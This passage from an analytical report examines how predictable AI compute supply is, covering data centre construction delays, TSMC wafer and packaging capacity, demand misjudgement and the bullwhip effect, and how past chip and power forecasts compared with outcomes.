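| Largest American campuses | 1 to 3.6 years | Start of construction to 1 gigawatt |
| Some new campuses | More than 4 years | Buying the land to delivery |

Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports the typical figure, which comes from Sightline Climate. Epoch AI compiled the figures for the largest campuses and has also argued that lead times lengthen as projects grow. Colossus 2, for which xAI projected 12 months, was at the short end of Epoch AI's range.

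A safe upper limit has to allow for the shortest of these times, which is well under a year. But the quickest projects were fairly small. Epoch AI estimates that the original Colossus needed about 300 megawatts even after xAI had expanded it. Adding several gigawatts to the American total within eight months would take many such projects at once, all competing for the same electricians and generators. Supply could therefore slightly exceed an upper limit set one year ahead, but is unlikely to exceed it by much.

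### Completion against announced dates

Satellite images give a few months' warning that a building will open. Epoch AI assumes that a site starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling equipment hasn't appeared. Like SemiAnalysis, it estimates a site's power from the size of the cooling plant. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, although they were almost exact at the two sites where the true cooling capacity was known. They differed from other evidence, such as the number of chips, by a factor of 1.5 or less where Epoch AI could compare them.

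In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five large campuses would reach 1 gigawatt of facility power, which includes cooling and losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and a separate page of its data give the campuses' later IT power, which is the power available to computing equipment. Multiplying IT power by 1.3, Epoch AI's usual ratio of facility power to IT power, gives an estimate of facility power to compare with the forecasts.

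| Campus | Forecast date for 1 gigawatt | Approximate facility power in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon for Anthropic, New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.35 gigawatts |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.23 gigawatts |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville | March 2026, borderline | No more than 0.88 gigawatts |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.88 gigawatts |
| Stargate, Abilene | July 2026 | 1.07 gigawatts |

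On these estimates, Prometheus was about six months late and still short of 1 gigawatt. Fayetteville was about eight months late, though Epoch AI had called it a borderline case. Fayetteville's figure is an upper limit, inferred from its rank below Prometheus. Abilene probably passed 1 gigawatt three or four months late. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) put it at 618 megawatts of IT power on 28 October, or about 0.8 gigawatts for the whole facility. The other two data centres had passed 1 gigawatt by November, but these figures don't show when.

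All five had wealthy owners, and they slipped by months rather than years. The plan for Abilene also changed little. Outsiders knew the eventual size of the campus better than they knew how much of it was working. In the October update, Epoch AI lowered the site's expected final power by only 2 per cent, from 843 to 824 megawatts, but raised its estimate of what was already running by 47 per cent.

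Broader surveys are less encouraging. Sightline found 140 projects due in 2026, totalling 16 gigawatts, and expected 30 to 50 per cent of them to slip into 2027 or later, according to E&E News' *Data center construction delays grow*. In 2025, 26 per cent of planned projects were not completed. In February, up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction. Those sites would miss 2026 at Sightline's typical building times, although a few could finish in time if they matched Amazon's eight months.

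SynMax, which sells analysis of satellite images, also found 40 per cent of sites at risk of delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. It expected major projects involving Microsoft and OpenAI to be more than three months late. But OpenAI, Oracle and two other companies said their projects were on schedule, PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* reports. In Texas, SynMax judged in its *ERCOT 2026 Vulcan Summer Analysis* (2026) that 3.1 of the 4.7 gigawatts due by August would probably be late, though about half of the total was for cryptocurrency mining.

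SemiAnalysis reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that their forecast for the end of the year had moved by only about 1 per cent in six months for data centres that the largest cloud companies build themselves in North America, and by less than 5 per cent for those that developers build and lease out. They attribute Sightline's result to its sample, which they think leans towards announcements by inexperienced developers. Sightline's world total of 16 gigawatts is also smaller than the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected in the United States alone, so Sightline probably does miss many projects.

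A forecast can stay the same and still be wrong, and 2026 wasn't over when SemiAnalysis made this claim. But the two firms' findings are compatible, because Sightline also found the worst delays among smaller and newer developers, and SemiAnalysis leaves most of those developers' early projects out of its 2026 figures.

Inexperienced builders can also deliver real projects late. DataOne, which is building the New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius, promised 25 megawatts by July 2025, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer than putting up the shell. DataOne delivered the first 25 megawatts in about October, and no more was running in mid-December. SemiAnalysis saw in satellite images that the remaining chillers weren't in place, almost three months after an executive had said the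 first building was about to be finished.

### How far ahead outsiders can see power

Outsiders can probably forecast total capacity about a year ahead for sites that have a customer, finance, equipment on order and a secure source of power. Most large campuses due within a year are already under construction, and the errors are mostly delays of a few months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If total capacity grew that fast, a ratio of 1.5 would correspond to just under six months' uncertainty about dates. Some individual sites have slipped by more than that, but the total could stay within the range even if some sites were late.

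Two years is enough time for builders to start and finish new sites, and a state government can halt connections with a few days' notice. For a forecast that far ahead, signed and financed sites give a reasonable lower estimate, after an allowance for cases like Oracle's in New Mexico. An upper estimate has to include campuses that nobody has started yet, powered by generators that don't appear in any grid queue. Air permits and pipeline filings can reveal some of these campuses a year or more before they open.

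Announced sites with no customer, finance or equipment are almost useless for predicting supply in a particular year. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* counts 387 projects announced in 2024 and 149 announced in 2023 that haven't started construction. SemiAnalysis moves early-stage projects to 2028 or later in its model, whatever opening date the developer gives.

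## Reallocated capacity, revised orders and uncertain demand

AI compute supply can grow even when no new fab opens, because manufacturers can take capacity from other products. Most of the growth in AI wafers since 2022 has probably come this way, so a forecast that counted only new fabs would have missed most of it. In May 2026 TSMC projected that demand for AI wafers would grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. TSMC's combined 3 and 5 nm capacity has grown by only about 25 per cent a year, or 2.4-fold over four years. If TSMC has met most of that demand, AI's share of its advanced wafers has risen about 4.5-fold. The comparison is rough, partly because some AI chips in 2022 used the 7 nm process.

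### Moving wafers from phones to AI chips

Phones are the most likely source of more N3 wafers for AI chips. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues estimated that phone chips would use 437,000 N3 wafers that year. Phone makers had placed orders expecting sales to grow by a few per cent. But the memory shortage was making phones more expensive, and there were already signs that sales would fall by 10 per cent or slightly more. TSMC could offer AI chip designers the wafers that phone makers no longer needed.

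The table gives SemiAnalysis's estimates of what those wafers could produce. The last two columns are alternatives, since each wafer can be used only once.

| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Extra TPUv7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | About 0.1 million | About 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,250 | About 0.7 million | About 1.5 million |

By Patel's figure, a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 55,000 3 nm wafers. Moving 5 per cent of phone makers' 437,000 wafers to AI would therefore support 0.4 gigawatts, and moving 25 per cent would support 2 gigawatts. The industry has recently added 20 to 30 gigawatts a year, so even moving 25 per cent would raise a year's supply by only 7 to 10 per cent. Moving all the wafers would add about 8 gigawatts, or 26 to 40 per cent, so taking wafers from phones can't push one year's supply beyond the ratio of 1.5.

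The shift probably lies between the two cases in the table. If phone makers ordered for 3 per cent growth and sales fell by 12 per cent, they would need about 15 per cent fewer chips. That would free 64,000 wafers, enough for 1.2 gigawatts of AI compute. The true figure could be lower, because N3 chips go mainly into expensive phones, whose buyers may be less sensitive to the price of memory.

Reallocation also takes time. Epoch AI assumes that a fab makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so wafers that TSMC switches to AI chips after early September won't add to shipments until the following year. TSMC can't switch a half-finished phone wafer, because the phone design is already printed on it. If TSMC starts phone wafers at a steady rate and learns in July that demand has fallen, it has to switch half of the remaining wafers to free 25 per cent of the year's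 total.

Some of the freed wafers may go to conventional processors. Chiam and colleagues write that TSMC gives AI infrastructure priority over consumer electronics, but they count server processors and networking chips as infrastructure. Patel says TSMC is keener to make Amazon's Graviton, a conventional server processor, than its Trainium AI chip, because it expects demand for processors to be more stable. AI agents also need more of these processors, and Wei told investors in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of the different types.

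Chiam and colleagues expect a larger shift in 2027, with AI's share of N3 output rising from just under 60 per cent to 86 per cent. That would give AI about 45 per cent more N3 wafers even if total output stayed the same, but AI designers could then gain only another 16 per cent by taking the rest. Reallocation can therefore support rapid growth for only a year or two. It may happen again at 2 nm, where phone makers are moving first and AI designers plan to follow.

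Patel's view that no more capacity can be shifted from phones and computers to AI is hard to reconcile with these estimates, which his own firm published in the same month as his interview. His view is closer to the truth for packaging and HBM, because AI already used almost all of that capacity.

### Why extra logic wafers may not become chips

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers already had over 90 per cent of CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, so taking all the rest would have increased their supply of each by at most about 11 per cent. It estimates that they had only about 12 per cent of the wafers made on 3 to 5 nm processes, so they could in principle have increased their supply of logic about eightfold. The 12 per cent figure covers several nodes, so it isn't comparable with SemiAnalysis's figure for N3 alone.

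Memory makers can produce more HBM by making less ordinary DRAM, but HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 per cent fall in shipments of phones, computers and other consumer devices would free DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80 per cent of the year's HBM demand. Because of the wafer ratio, the freed wafers would meet only 20 to 27 per cent of that demand.

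Chiam and colleagues expected a smaller fall, of 10 to 15 per cent. By the same conversion, a 10 per cent fall would free enough wafers to meet 8 to 11 per cent of HBM demand. They also think memory makers had already planned for a fall of this size. If so, adding the freed wafers to the companies' planned output would count them twice. AI servers also need more ordinary DRAM. Each conventional processor in a Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor.

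Packaging is another obstacle. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the number of N3 wafers it expects to have for AI. If phone makers unexpectedly gave up wafers, there might be no packaging lines ready for the additional dies. Outside firms could take some of the work. Nvidia, for example, used Amkor to package H200 chips for China when it learned that the United States would grant export licences. TSMC would have to store any dies those firms couldn't take, and the chips would arrive later.

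### Google's late order

Patel's account of Google's TPU orders suggests that customers who ask late get little extra capacity. He reconstructed it from data on wafer orders and data centre deals and calls it "the narrative I've spun myself", so the conversations in it may not have happened as he describes.

According to Patel, Google increased its TPU orders several times over six weeks early in the third quarter of 2025. The rise was so sudden that Google had to explain it to TSMC. Much of it was for Anthropic, whose computing team saw the demand coming before Google did. Use of Google's own AI products then grew quickly, and Google asked for more. TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps provide 5 to 10 per cent more for 2026, but would work on providing more for 2027.

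If this is right, the limit on Google's supply for 2026 became much tighter in the second half of 2025. Total world supply probably changed less than Google's orders did. Google and Amazon had both had chip delays, and TSMC may have given Google some capacity it would otherwise have sold to another customer. Google also installed large numbers of Nvidia GPUs because it couldn't get enough TPUs to fill its data centres, so the shortage affected which chips it installed more than the total amount of compute.

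Customers have responded to the shortage by asking for capacity earlier. In September 2026 the chief executive of MediaTek, which designs phone chips and custom AI chips, said it had asked TSMC and ASE for more capacity from 2027 to 2029, the Taipei Times (2026) reports. A month later ASML said customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026). Early requests give manufacturers more time to build, but customers have to guess their needs three or four years ahead.

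### TSMC's tool estimate nearly doubled

TSMC also underestimated how much equipment it would need. By July 2026, its estimate of the number of tools it would have to buy to meet customers' demand in 2026 was 1.9 times what it had been at the end of 2025. Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, gave this figure at an industry event on 2 September and said he had not seen demand change so much or so often in 30 years.

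The reports all give the 1.9 figure but differ on the estimate that preceded it. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *SEMICON／侯永清：AI需求劇增30年首見 台積電所需採購設備超預期* (2026) quotes Hou as saying that the estimate reached 1.5 times the original within one quarter, and Focus Taiwan (2026) gives the same figure. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*, a Korean report that cites Bloomberg and Taiwanese media, gives 1.25 instead. The 1.5 figure is better supported because UDN quotes Hou directly. 박 and Caixin's *Business Brief (Sept. 3)* (2026) also describe the figures as quarterly purchasing needs, while UDN's quotation refers to the tools needed for the year's demand.

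TSMC's planned spending rose much less than its demand for equipment. Its 2026 capital budget rose from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, or about 15 per cent at the midpoint, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (2026). The Taipei Times reports that TSMC's outlays rose by 90 per cent, but this contradicts the company's own budget, and the newspaper probably confused spending with equipment demand.

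Buildings alone can't explain the gap between 90 and 15 per cent. If tools made up 70 per cent of the original $54 billion midpoint, buying 90 per cent more at the same average price would cost another $34 billion, but the budget rose by only $8 billion. Many of the extra tools may be cheaper ones, for packaging or testing. TSMC may also pay for many of them after 2026, or be unable to get them at all. Hou said that toolmakers couldn't double their output at once and that a shortage of construction workers was slowing new fabs, according to UDN's *AI需求半年翻近倍 台積電侯永清：建廠速度提升5倍仍追不上*.

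Spending since July suggests that much of the equipment was still to come. TSMC spent $15.7 billion in the second quarter but, even after raising its budget, only $13.8 billion in the third. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* puts the total for the first nine months at $40.6 billion. TSMC left the budget unchanged in October, so to meet it the company would have to spend at least $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40 per cent more than in the third. Payments don't track deliveries exactly, but these figures show no sign of a rapid increase in installed tools.

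Output in 2026 also changed much less than the tool estimate, since even TSMC's revenue forecast rose by only about 11 per cent between April and October. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) mentions strong shipments of 2 nm chips, which come from capacity TSMC had planned years earlier. Customers wanted far more than TSMC had expected, but the company could make only a little more within the year. The revision is therefore evidence that supply is predictable a few months ahead, even when demand is not.

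Revised tool orders are a bigger problem for longer forecasts. Suppose TSMC has 100 tools and planned to buy 25 more, which would raise its capacity by 25 per cent. If it buys 1.9 times as many as planned, it will have 147.5 tools instead of 125, and 18 per cent more capacity than planned. The effect is modest in the first year because most wafers still come from existing tools. But if TSMC exceeded its plans by the same proportion every year, its capacity would be 39 per cent higher than planned after two years and 64 per cent higher after three, which is outside the 1.5 range.

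The revision also shows that a company's purchasing plan is a weak guide to later supply until the company has placed its orders. TSMC's own plan was badly wrong within six months. Outside analysts did no better at predicting its spending. Just before the July announcement, they expected a 2026 budget of $53.6 billion on average, according to S&P Global (2026). The midpoint of TSMC's new range was 16 per cent higher.

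### Why suppliers misjudge demand

A buyer who needs 100 chips and fears a shortage may order 100 from each of two suppliers, planning to cancel one order when the other arrives. The suppliers then see demand for 200. Rasgon told Tom's Hardware that customers also hoard the chips they have, and that demand can look artificially large until delivery times shorten and cancellations begin. Double ordering makes order books unreliable, but Rasgon exaggerates when he says chip executives' real visibility of demand is "precisely zero", because TSMC can at least see which data centres its customers are building.

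AI chip designers can together overstate demand even if none of them orders anything twice. Patel says many data centres under construction could use either GPUs or TPUs. Nvidia and Google can therefore both plan chips for the same building, and TSMC receives requests from both. Wei told investors that each customer gives him an honest figure but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive is aggressive. TSMC compares customers' requests with its own estimate of the whole market. It also checks the progress of data centres, down to the racks, to make sure its chips won't go into storage.

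Stockpiles can make orders swing even more. Suppose cloud companies' customers need 100 chips a quarter, and the cloud companies, server makers and chip designers each keep one quarter's supply in stock. Demand then rises to 110 a quarter and stays there. The cloud companies order 120 chips, 110 to meet demand and 10 to enlarge their stock. The server makers order 140, 120 to fill those orders and 20 to enlarge their own stock, and the chip designers order 180 for the same reason.

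| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that final customers need | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Cloud companies' orders | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Server makers' orders | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Chip designers' orders | 100 | 180 | 60 |

A 10 per cent rise in final demand has become an 80 per cent rise in orders at the fab, followed by a fall of two thirds. Supply-chain managers call this the bullwhip effect. Real companies adjust their stocks more gradually, and stocks are small when every chip goes straight into a server, so actual swings should be milder. Tool orders can swing sharply even without stockpiles, because a chipmaker buys most of its tools to expand. A small change in the capacity it wants can therefore greatly change how many it orders, as in the 100-tool example.

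Patel describes the opposite error, in which each supplier along the chain builds less than its customer asks for. If three suppliers in a row each build 10 per cent less, the last one builds only 73 per cent of what the original customer wanted. The bullwhip effect can lead to this underbuilding, because suppliers who have seen inflated orders before have good reason to discount new ones, and they then build too little when the demand turns out to be real. Patel says that people in the industry keep telling SemiAnalysis its forecasts are too high, and that even after accepting that one was right, they say the same about the next. He sells those forecasts, so his account of who was right is partly self-serving, but TSMC's tool revision supports it for 2026.

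Past gluts explain much of this caution. Ben Bajarin of Creative Strategies told Tom's Hardware that chipmakers don't want capacity they can't use seven or eight years later, and that memory makers in particular remember earlier booms and busts. Micron has said it can supply only about half to two thirds of the demand it expects from key customers. Bajarin also said that "nobody's scaling up" wafer or substrate capacity, but TSMC has since done so. By September it had nearly 20 plants under construction at once, compared with four or five in the past.

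Despite this expansion, TSMC's Wei said in July that he wasn't sure whether demand would dip before 2029 or 2030, although he expected it to be very strong until then. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong said chipmakers would quickly feel the effect if the largest buyers slowed their spending, whether because funding costs rose or because AI companies slowed the development of new models.

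### How binding are the orders?

Contract terms determine how quickly a fall in demand would reduce supply. An order the customer can cancel for free is little better than a forecast. If the customer can't cancel, it has to pay even when it no longer wants the chips. A prepayment protects the supplier more, because the supplier already has the money.

Many AI orders are hard to cancel. Nvidia has non-cancellable orders at TSMC, and Patel says it also has about $90 billion of long-term contracts and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers in March 2026. Among Nvidia's customers, CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has more than 98 per cent of its computing capacity on contracts longer than three years, and OpenAI has signed five-year deals for most of the compute it uses. So if demand weakened next year, manufacturers would still have good reason to make and deliver much of what customers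 had ordered.

A binding order still depends on the customer being able to pay. Investors shared suppliers' doubts about OpenAI's finances in the second half of 2025, and Patel says shares in Oracle and CoreWeave fell as a result. If a large AI company failed to pay, its cloud suppliers would still owe money for the chips and buildings they had ordered, and some might not be able to pay either.

Contracts also protect new fabs less than existing ones. If a memory maker signs a three-year contract when it starts building a fab, and construction takes two years, the contract covers only the first year of the fab's output. The company has to judge whether demand will last long enough after that to recover the rest of the fab's cost. Long contracts therefore make supply more predictable for the next few years, but they don't determine how much capacity suppliers will build for later years.

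Suppliers do cut planned capacity when they lack customers, as Intel did when it delayed its first Ohio fab by at least five years. Rasgon says Intel also sold tools for an older generation of chips "for pennies on the dollar", and that this is partly why it later ran short. He doesn't say whether demand had fallen when Intel sold them, so Ohio is the clearer example of weak demand leading a company to cut capacity.

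A company can cancel a fab or sell its tools much faster than it can replace them. Like the memory makers' cuts of 2023, cuts made after a fall in AI demand in 2027 could therefore reduce supply in 2029 or 2030, even if demand has recovered by then.

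## How past supply forecasts turned out and the horizon they imply

If the top of a forecaster's range is 1.5 times the bottom, the range extends a factor of about 1.22 above and below the central estimate. A central estimate therefore passes the test if the outcome is within a factor of 1.22 of it. We can use this rule to score forecasts that gave no range, as most did not.

### What counts as the outcome

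Epoch AI's sales data add up to about 5.3 million H100-equivalents sold in 2024 and 6.9 million sold in total by the end of that year. The total is a little low because the data start in 2022 for Nvidia and only in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that, of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were running if installation took three months, but only 12 million if it took six. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by late 2025, which favours the higher figure. But Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, which would add to the delay between sale and use.

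The estimates also change. In January 2026, Epoch AI's total was just over 15 million H100 equivalents (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026), partly because the data didn't yet cover all of 2025. A forecast of 18 million for the end of 2025 would have looked too high in January and too low by May, so we can't conclude much from an error of 10 per cent.

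### The total stock in 2025 and 2026

The best test of a whole-chain forecast comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, the scenario of AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It predicted a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027, with no range around these figures.

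Dean expected computing power per unit of chip area to rise 1.35-fold a year, as it had in the past, and the area of AI chips produced to rise 1.65-fold a year, and he multiplied the two rates. To get the second rate, he assumed that CoWoS and HBM capacity would each double every year, faster than the 1.6-fold growth that suppliers had announced. He divided that doubling by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make.

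His forecast for the end of 2025 was good. Chip designers had sold about 11 per cent more than he predicted. The running stock was 11 per cent below his forecast if installation took three months, and 33 per cent below if it took six. The stock was tripling each year, so sales were about one month ahead of his forecast, and the running stock was about one or four months behind it, depending on installation time.

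However, two errors in Dean's forecast partly cancelled. He thought the stock was 8.5 million at the end of 2024, compared with 6.9 million in Epoch AI's later data, and he expected it to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, but it nearly tripled. Most of the difference in the starting stock comes from older chips, some of which Epoch AI leaves out. His estimate of 5 million for 2024 production was close to Epoch AI's 5.3 million. He predicted production of 11 million in 2025, but it was at least 13 million.

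Dean's forecast of 40 million chips for the end of 2026 looks too low if it refers to chips sold. Epoch AI's data put the stock at about 12.7 million in mid-2025. At the 2.6-fold annual growth Epoch AI later reported, the total would be about 33 million in mid-2026 and 53 million at the end of the year, a third more than Dean forecast. If he meant chips running, his forecast may turn out to be close, since between 33 and 42 million would be running by then, depending on whether installation takes six months or three.

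In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project judged that compute growth was mostly on pace with its scenario, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess, though it was very unsure, was that no leading company had run one much larger than that for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Across all the measurable predictions, progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The average rises to 75 per cent when each of the 15 predictions counts equally, and because seven of them concerned compute, this suggests that the compute forecasts did better than the others. AI Futures Project was grading its own work, but Epoch AI's data support its judgement on the total stock of compute.

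### Errors in chips, performance and power

Dean's forecast of chip performance was accurate, at least for Nvidia. He expected the average chip made in 2025 to do 1.22 times as much computation per unit of area as an H100. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.5 times as much computation as an H100 on roughly twice the silicon, or 1.26 times as much per unit of area. If other designers' chips improved about as much, most of the error in Dean's 2025 production figure came from underestimating how much silicon the industry would package.

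Epoch AI's data cover Nvidia's sales only to late October 2025, but if the fourth quarter matched the third, its sales grew as follows:

| Nvidia AI chips, 2025 compared with 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Finished chips | 1.1-fold |
| Processor dies | 1.8-fold |
| Computing power | 2.5-fold |

In August 2024 Epoch AI forecast that production of GPU dies would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year. Nvidia's die production grew by about 80 per cent in 2025, which was within that range. The range would have been too high as a forecast of growth in finished chips and too low for growth in computing power.

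Dean's forecast would have worked well for planning chip purchases, but it underestimated power. He forecast that AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The chips sold by the end of September had a combined rated power of about 11 gigawatts, which is usually doubled to cover the rest of the site, giving about 22 gigawatts. Even if those chips took three months to install, his forecast was about a third too low. He had assumed that new capacity would need 750 watts per H100-equivalent, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips need about 950 to 1,100 watts on Epoch AI's figures, and an H100 needs about 1,400.

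### Forecasts for parts of the chain

Epoch AI's August 2024 report also contains several forecasts for single components, some its own and some quoted from companies and analysts. The target dates in 2024 and 2025 have now passed.

The report quoted a forecast that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Epoch AI now estimates that Nvidia sold 2.7 million H100s and H200s. The two counts don't cover exactly the same chips, but the H200 is a later version of the H100 with more memory and uses the same processor and packaging lines. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, about 2.3 million, is above the forecast range.

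For logic, Epoch AI put TSMC's 3 and 5 nm capacity at 2.2 million wafers a year in early 2024 and expected leading-edge output to grow by 5 to 20 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that TSMC shipped about 2.2 million of these wafers in 2024 and 3.4 million in 2025, up 53 per cent. Output grew faster than forecast partly because TSMC had been running some of these lines well below capacity in 2023, so it could raise output faster than it added tools. Epoch AI's estimate of the outcome may also be slightly too high, since it was derived from revenue at a fixed wafer price, and SemiAnalysis's count of 3 nm wafers for 2025 is 7 per cent lower.

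Memory and packaging also grew faster than suppliers had indicated. SK Hynix projected that HBM demand would grow by 60 per cent a year, probably measured in revenue. The market grew by 94 per cent, from $18 billion in 2024 to about $35 billion in 2025, though some of the increase may reflect higher prices. TSMC planned to increase CoWoS capacity by 60 per cent a year, which implied about 54,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Estimates of capacity at that date range from 65,000 to 75,000.

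### Did supply-chain knowledge improve the forecasts?

The table compares each forecast with a trend that extends the growth forecasters could already see. Where a forecast was a range, the table uses the midpoint. The wafer trend uses TSMC's average capacity growth from 2014 to 2023. The other trends use growth in the latest year that forecasters could measure or estimate at the time.

| Quantity | Forecast | Trend | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast | Outcome ÷ trend |
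|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s and H200s, 2024 | 1.7 million | No comparable trend | 2.7 million | 1.54 | |
| 3 and 5 nm wafers, 2025 | 2.5 million | 2.4 million | 3.4 million | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Growth in Nvidia dies, 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| Growth in HBM, 2025 | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2025 | 54,000 | 80,000 | 70,000 | 1.29 | 0.88 |
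| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 18 million | 20 million | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 38 million | 53 million on present course | 1.33 | 1.39 |

All six forecasts whose dates have passed were too low. Three were within a factor of 1.22 of the actual figure, although HBM was close to that limit. For wafers, dies and HBM, forecasts based on supply-chain knowledge were slightly more accurate than extrapolating the trend, but for CoWoS they were less accurate. Dean forecast a total stock of 18 million for 2025 by studying packaging and memory, and repeating the 2.1-fold growth that his figures show for 2024 gives the same number.

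The comparison depends on which trend a forecaster extends. Dean thought annual production had risen from 2 million to 5 million H100-equivalents in 2024. Repeating that 2.5-fold growth in production gives a stock of 21 million at the end of 2025 and 52 million at the end of 2026, better than his forecast in both years. But Epoch AI's later data show that production in 2024 was about four times that of 2023. Repeating that growth would have predicted production of nearly 22 million in 2025, but actual production was about 13 million. Nobody could have known in advance which growth rate would give the better forecast.

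Knowledge of the supply chain was more useful for identifying bottlenecks. Dean and Epoch AI both expected packaging and HBM to limit chip production in the near term, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that they did in 2025. But Dean also thought wafers were very unlikely to become the bottleneck before the end of 2027. He missed the N3 shortage that SemiAnalysis described in March 2026 because he looked at 3 and 5 nm capacity together, where AI's share was still small.

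None of the scored forecasts covers a slowdown, such as one caused by full cleanrooms or a halt to grid connections, so the table can't show how much tracking construction improves forecasts when the trend changes.

### The course towards 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 report mainly examined whether AI companies could keep increasing the size of training runs about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as the one for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. The report did not address whether anyone would pay for it.

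| Limit in 2030 | Supply available to one training run | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one location | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several American sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents, median 100 million | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

Epoch AI estimated the power requirement by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training run used 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the power again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

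The 100 million chips are for one company's training run, so the world total must be much larger. Epoch AI assumed that one company would hold 10 to 40 per cent of the world's stock and use about 80 per cent of its share for training. That implies a world stock of roughly 310 million to 1.25 billion H100-equivalents. The stock was 20 million at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow 1.7- to 2.3-fold a year to reach that range by the end of 2030. Recent growth has been 2.6-fold a year, so the median forecast is on course even if growth slows considerably. The forecast was imprecise, however, because the top of its range is 20 times the bottom.

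Epoch AI's power forecast already looks much too low. Its central estimate was that American AI data centres would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 gigawatts in 2030. At a constant growth rate, they would have reached 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. If about 70 per cent of the world's AI capacity is in the United States, as Patel estimates, the country had roughly 12 to 15 gigawatts by then, about twice the forecast level. Patel expected it to add another 20 gigawatts in 2026, which would take the total past 30 gigawatts about four years earlier than Epoch AI forecast.

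Epoch AI deliberately made a conservative estimate, relying heavily on utilities' growth plans. It assumed growth of 15 per cent a year for all data centres, less than the 20 per cent SemiAnalysis recorded from 2019 to 2023, so extending the past trend would have been more accurate. Epoch AI also thought power would probably be the first constraint, but chips have been at least as scarce so far.

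A correct forecast of chips doesn't guarantee a correct forecast of training runs. If AI Futures Project's guess about GPT-4.5 is right, the largest run fell behind the fourfold trend in 2025 while the stock of chips nearly tripled. Supply only limits the size of a single run, because companies can divide their chips among many experiments and customers.

### How far the record can be trusted

The evidence is thin. Five of the six scored forecasts appear in one report, and they overlap because an H100 needs a wafer, HBM and CoWoS packaging. Only three forecasts came with ranges, and two of the outcomes fell outside them. Three ranges are too few to show whether forecasters' 80 per cent ranges contain 80 per cent of outcomes.

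Newer forecasts may not provide independent evidence. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's, which used Epoch AI's trend for chip performance. Open forecasting platforms have added little so far. The Metaculus question *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) had no forecasters about a month after it opened.

The table may also overstate how accurate supply forecasts are, because authors are more likely to revisit forecasts that did well and research firms publish only some of theirs. SemiAnalysis, for instance, forecast that North American data centre capacity would reach 48 gigawatts at the end of 2024, but its full forecasting record isn't public. Forecasts available to company planners and paying clients could still be more accurate than the table suggests.

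### Horizons by stage

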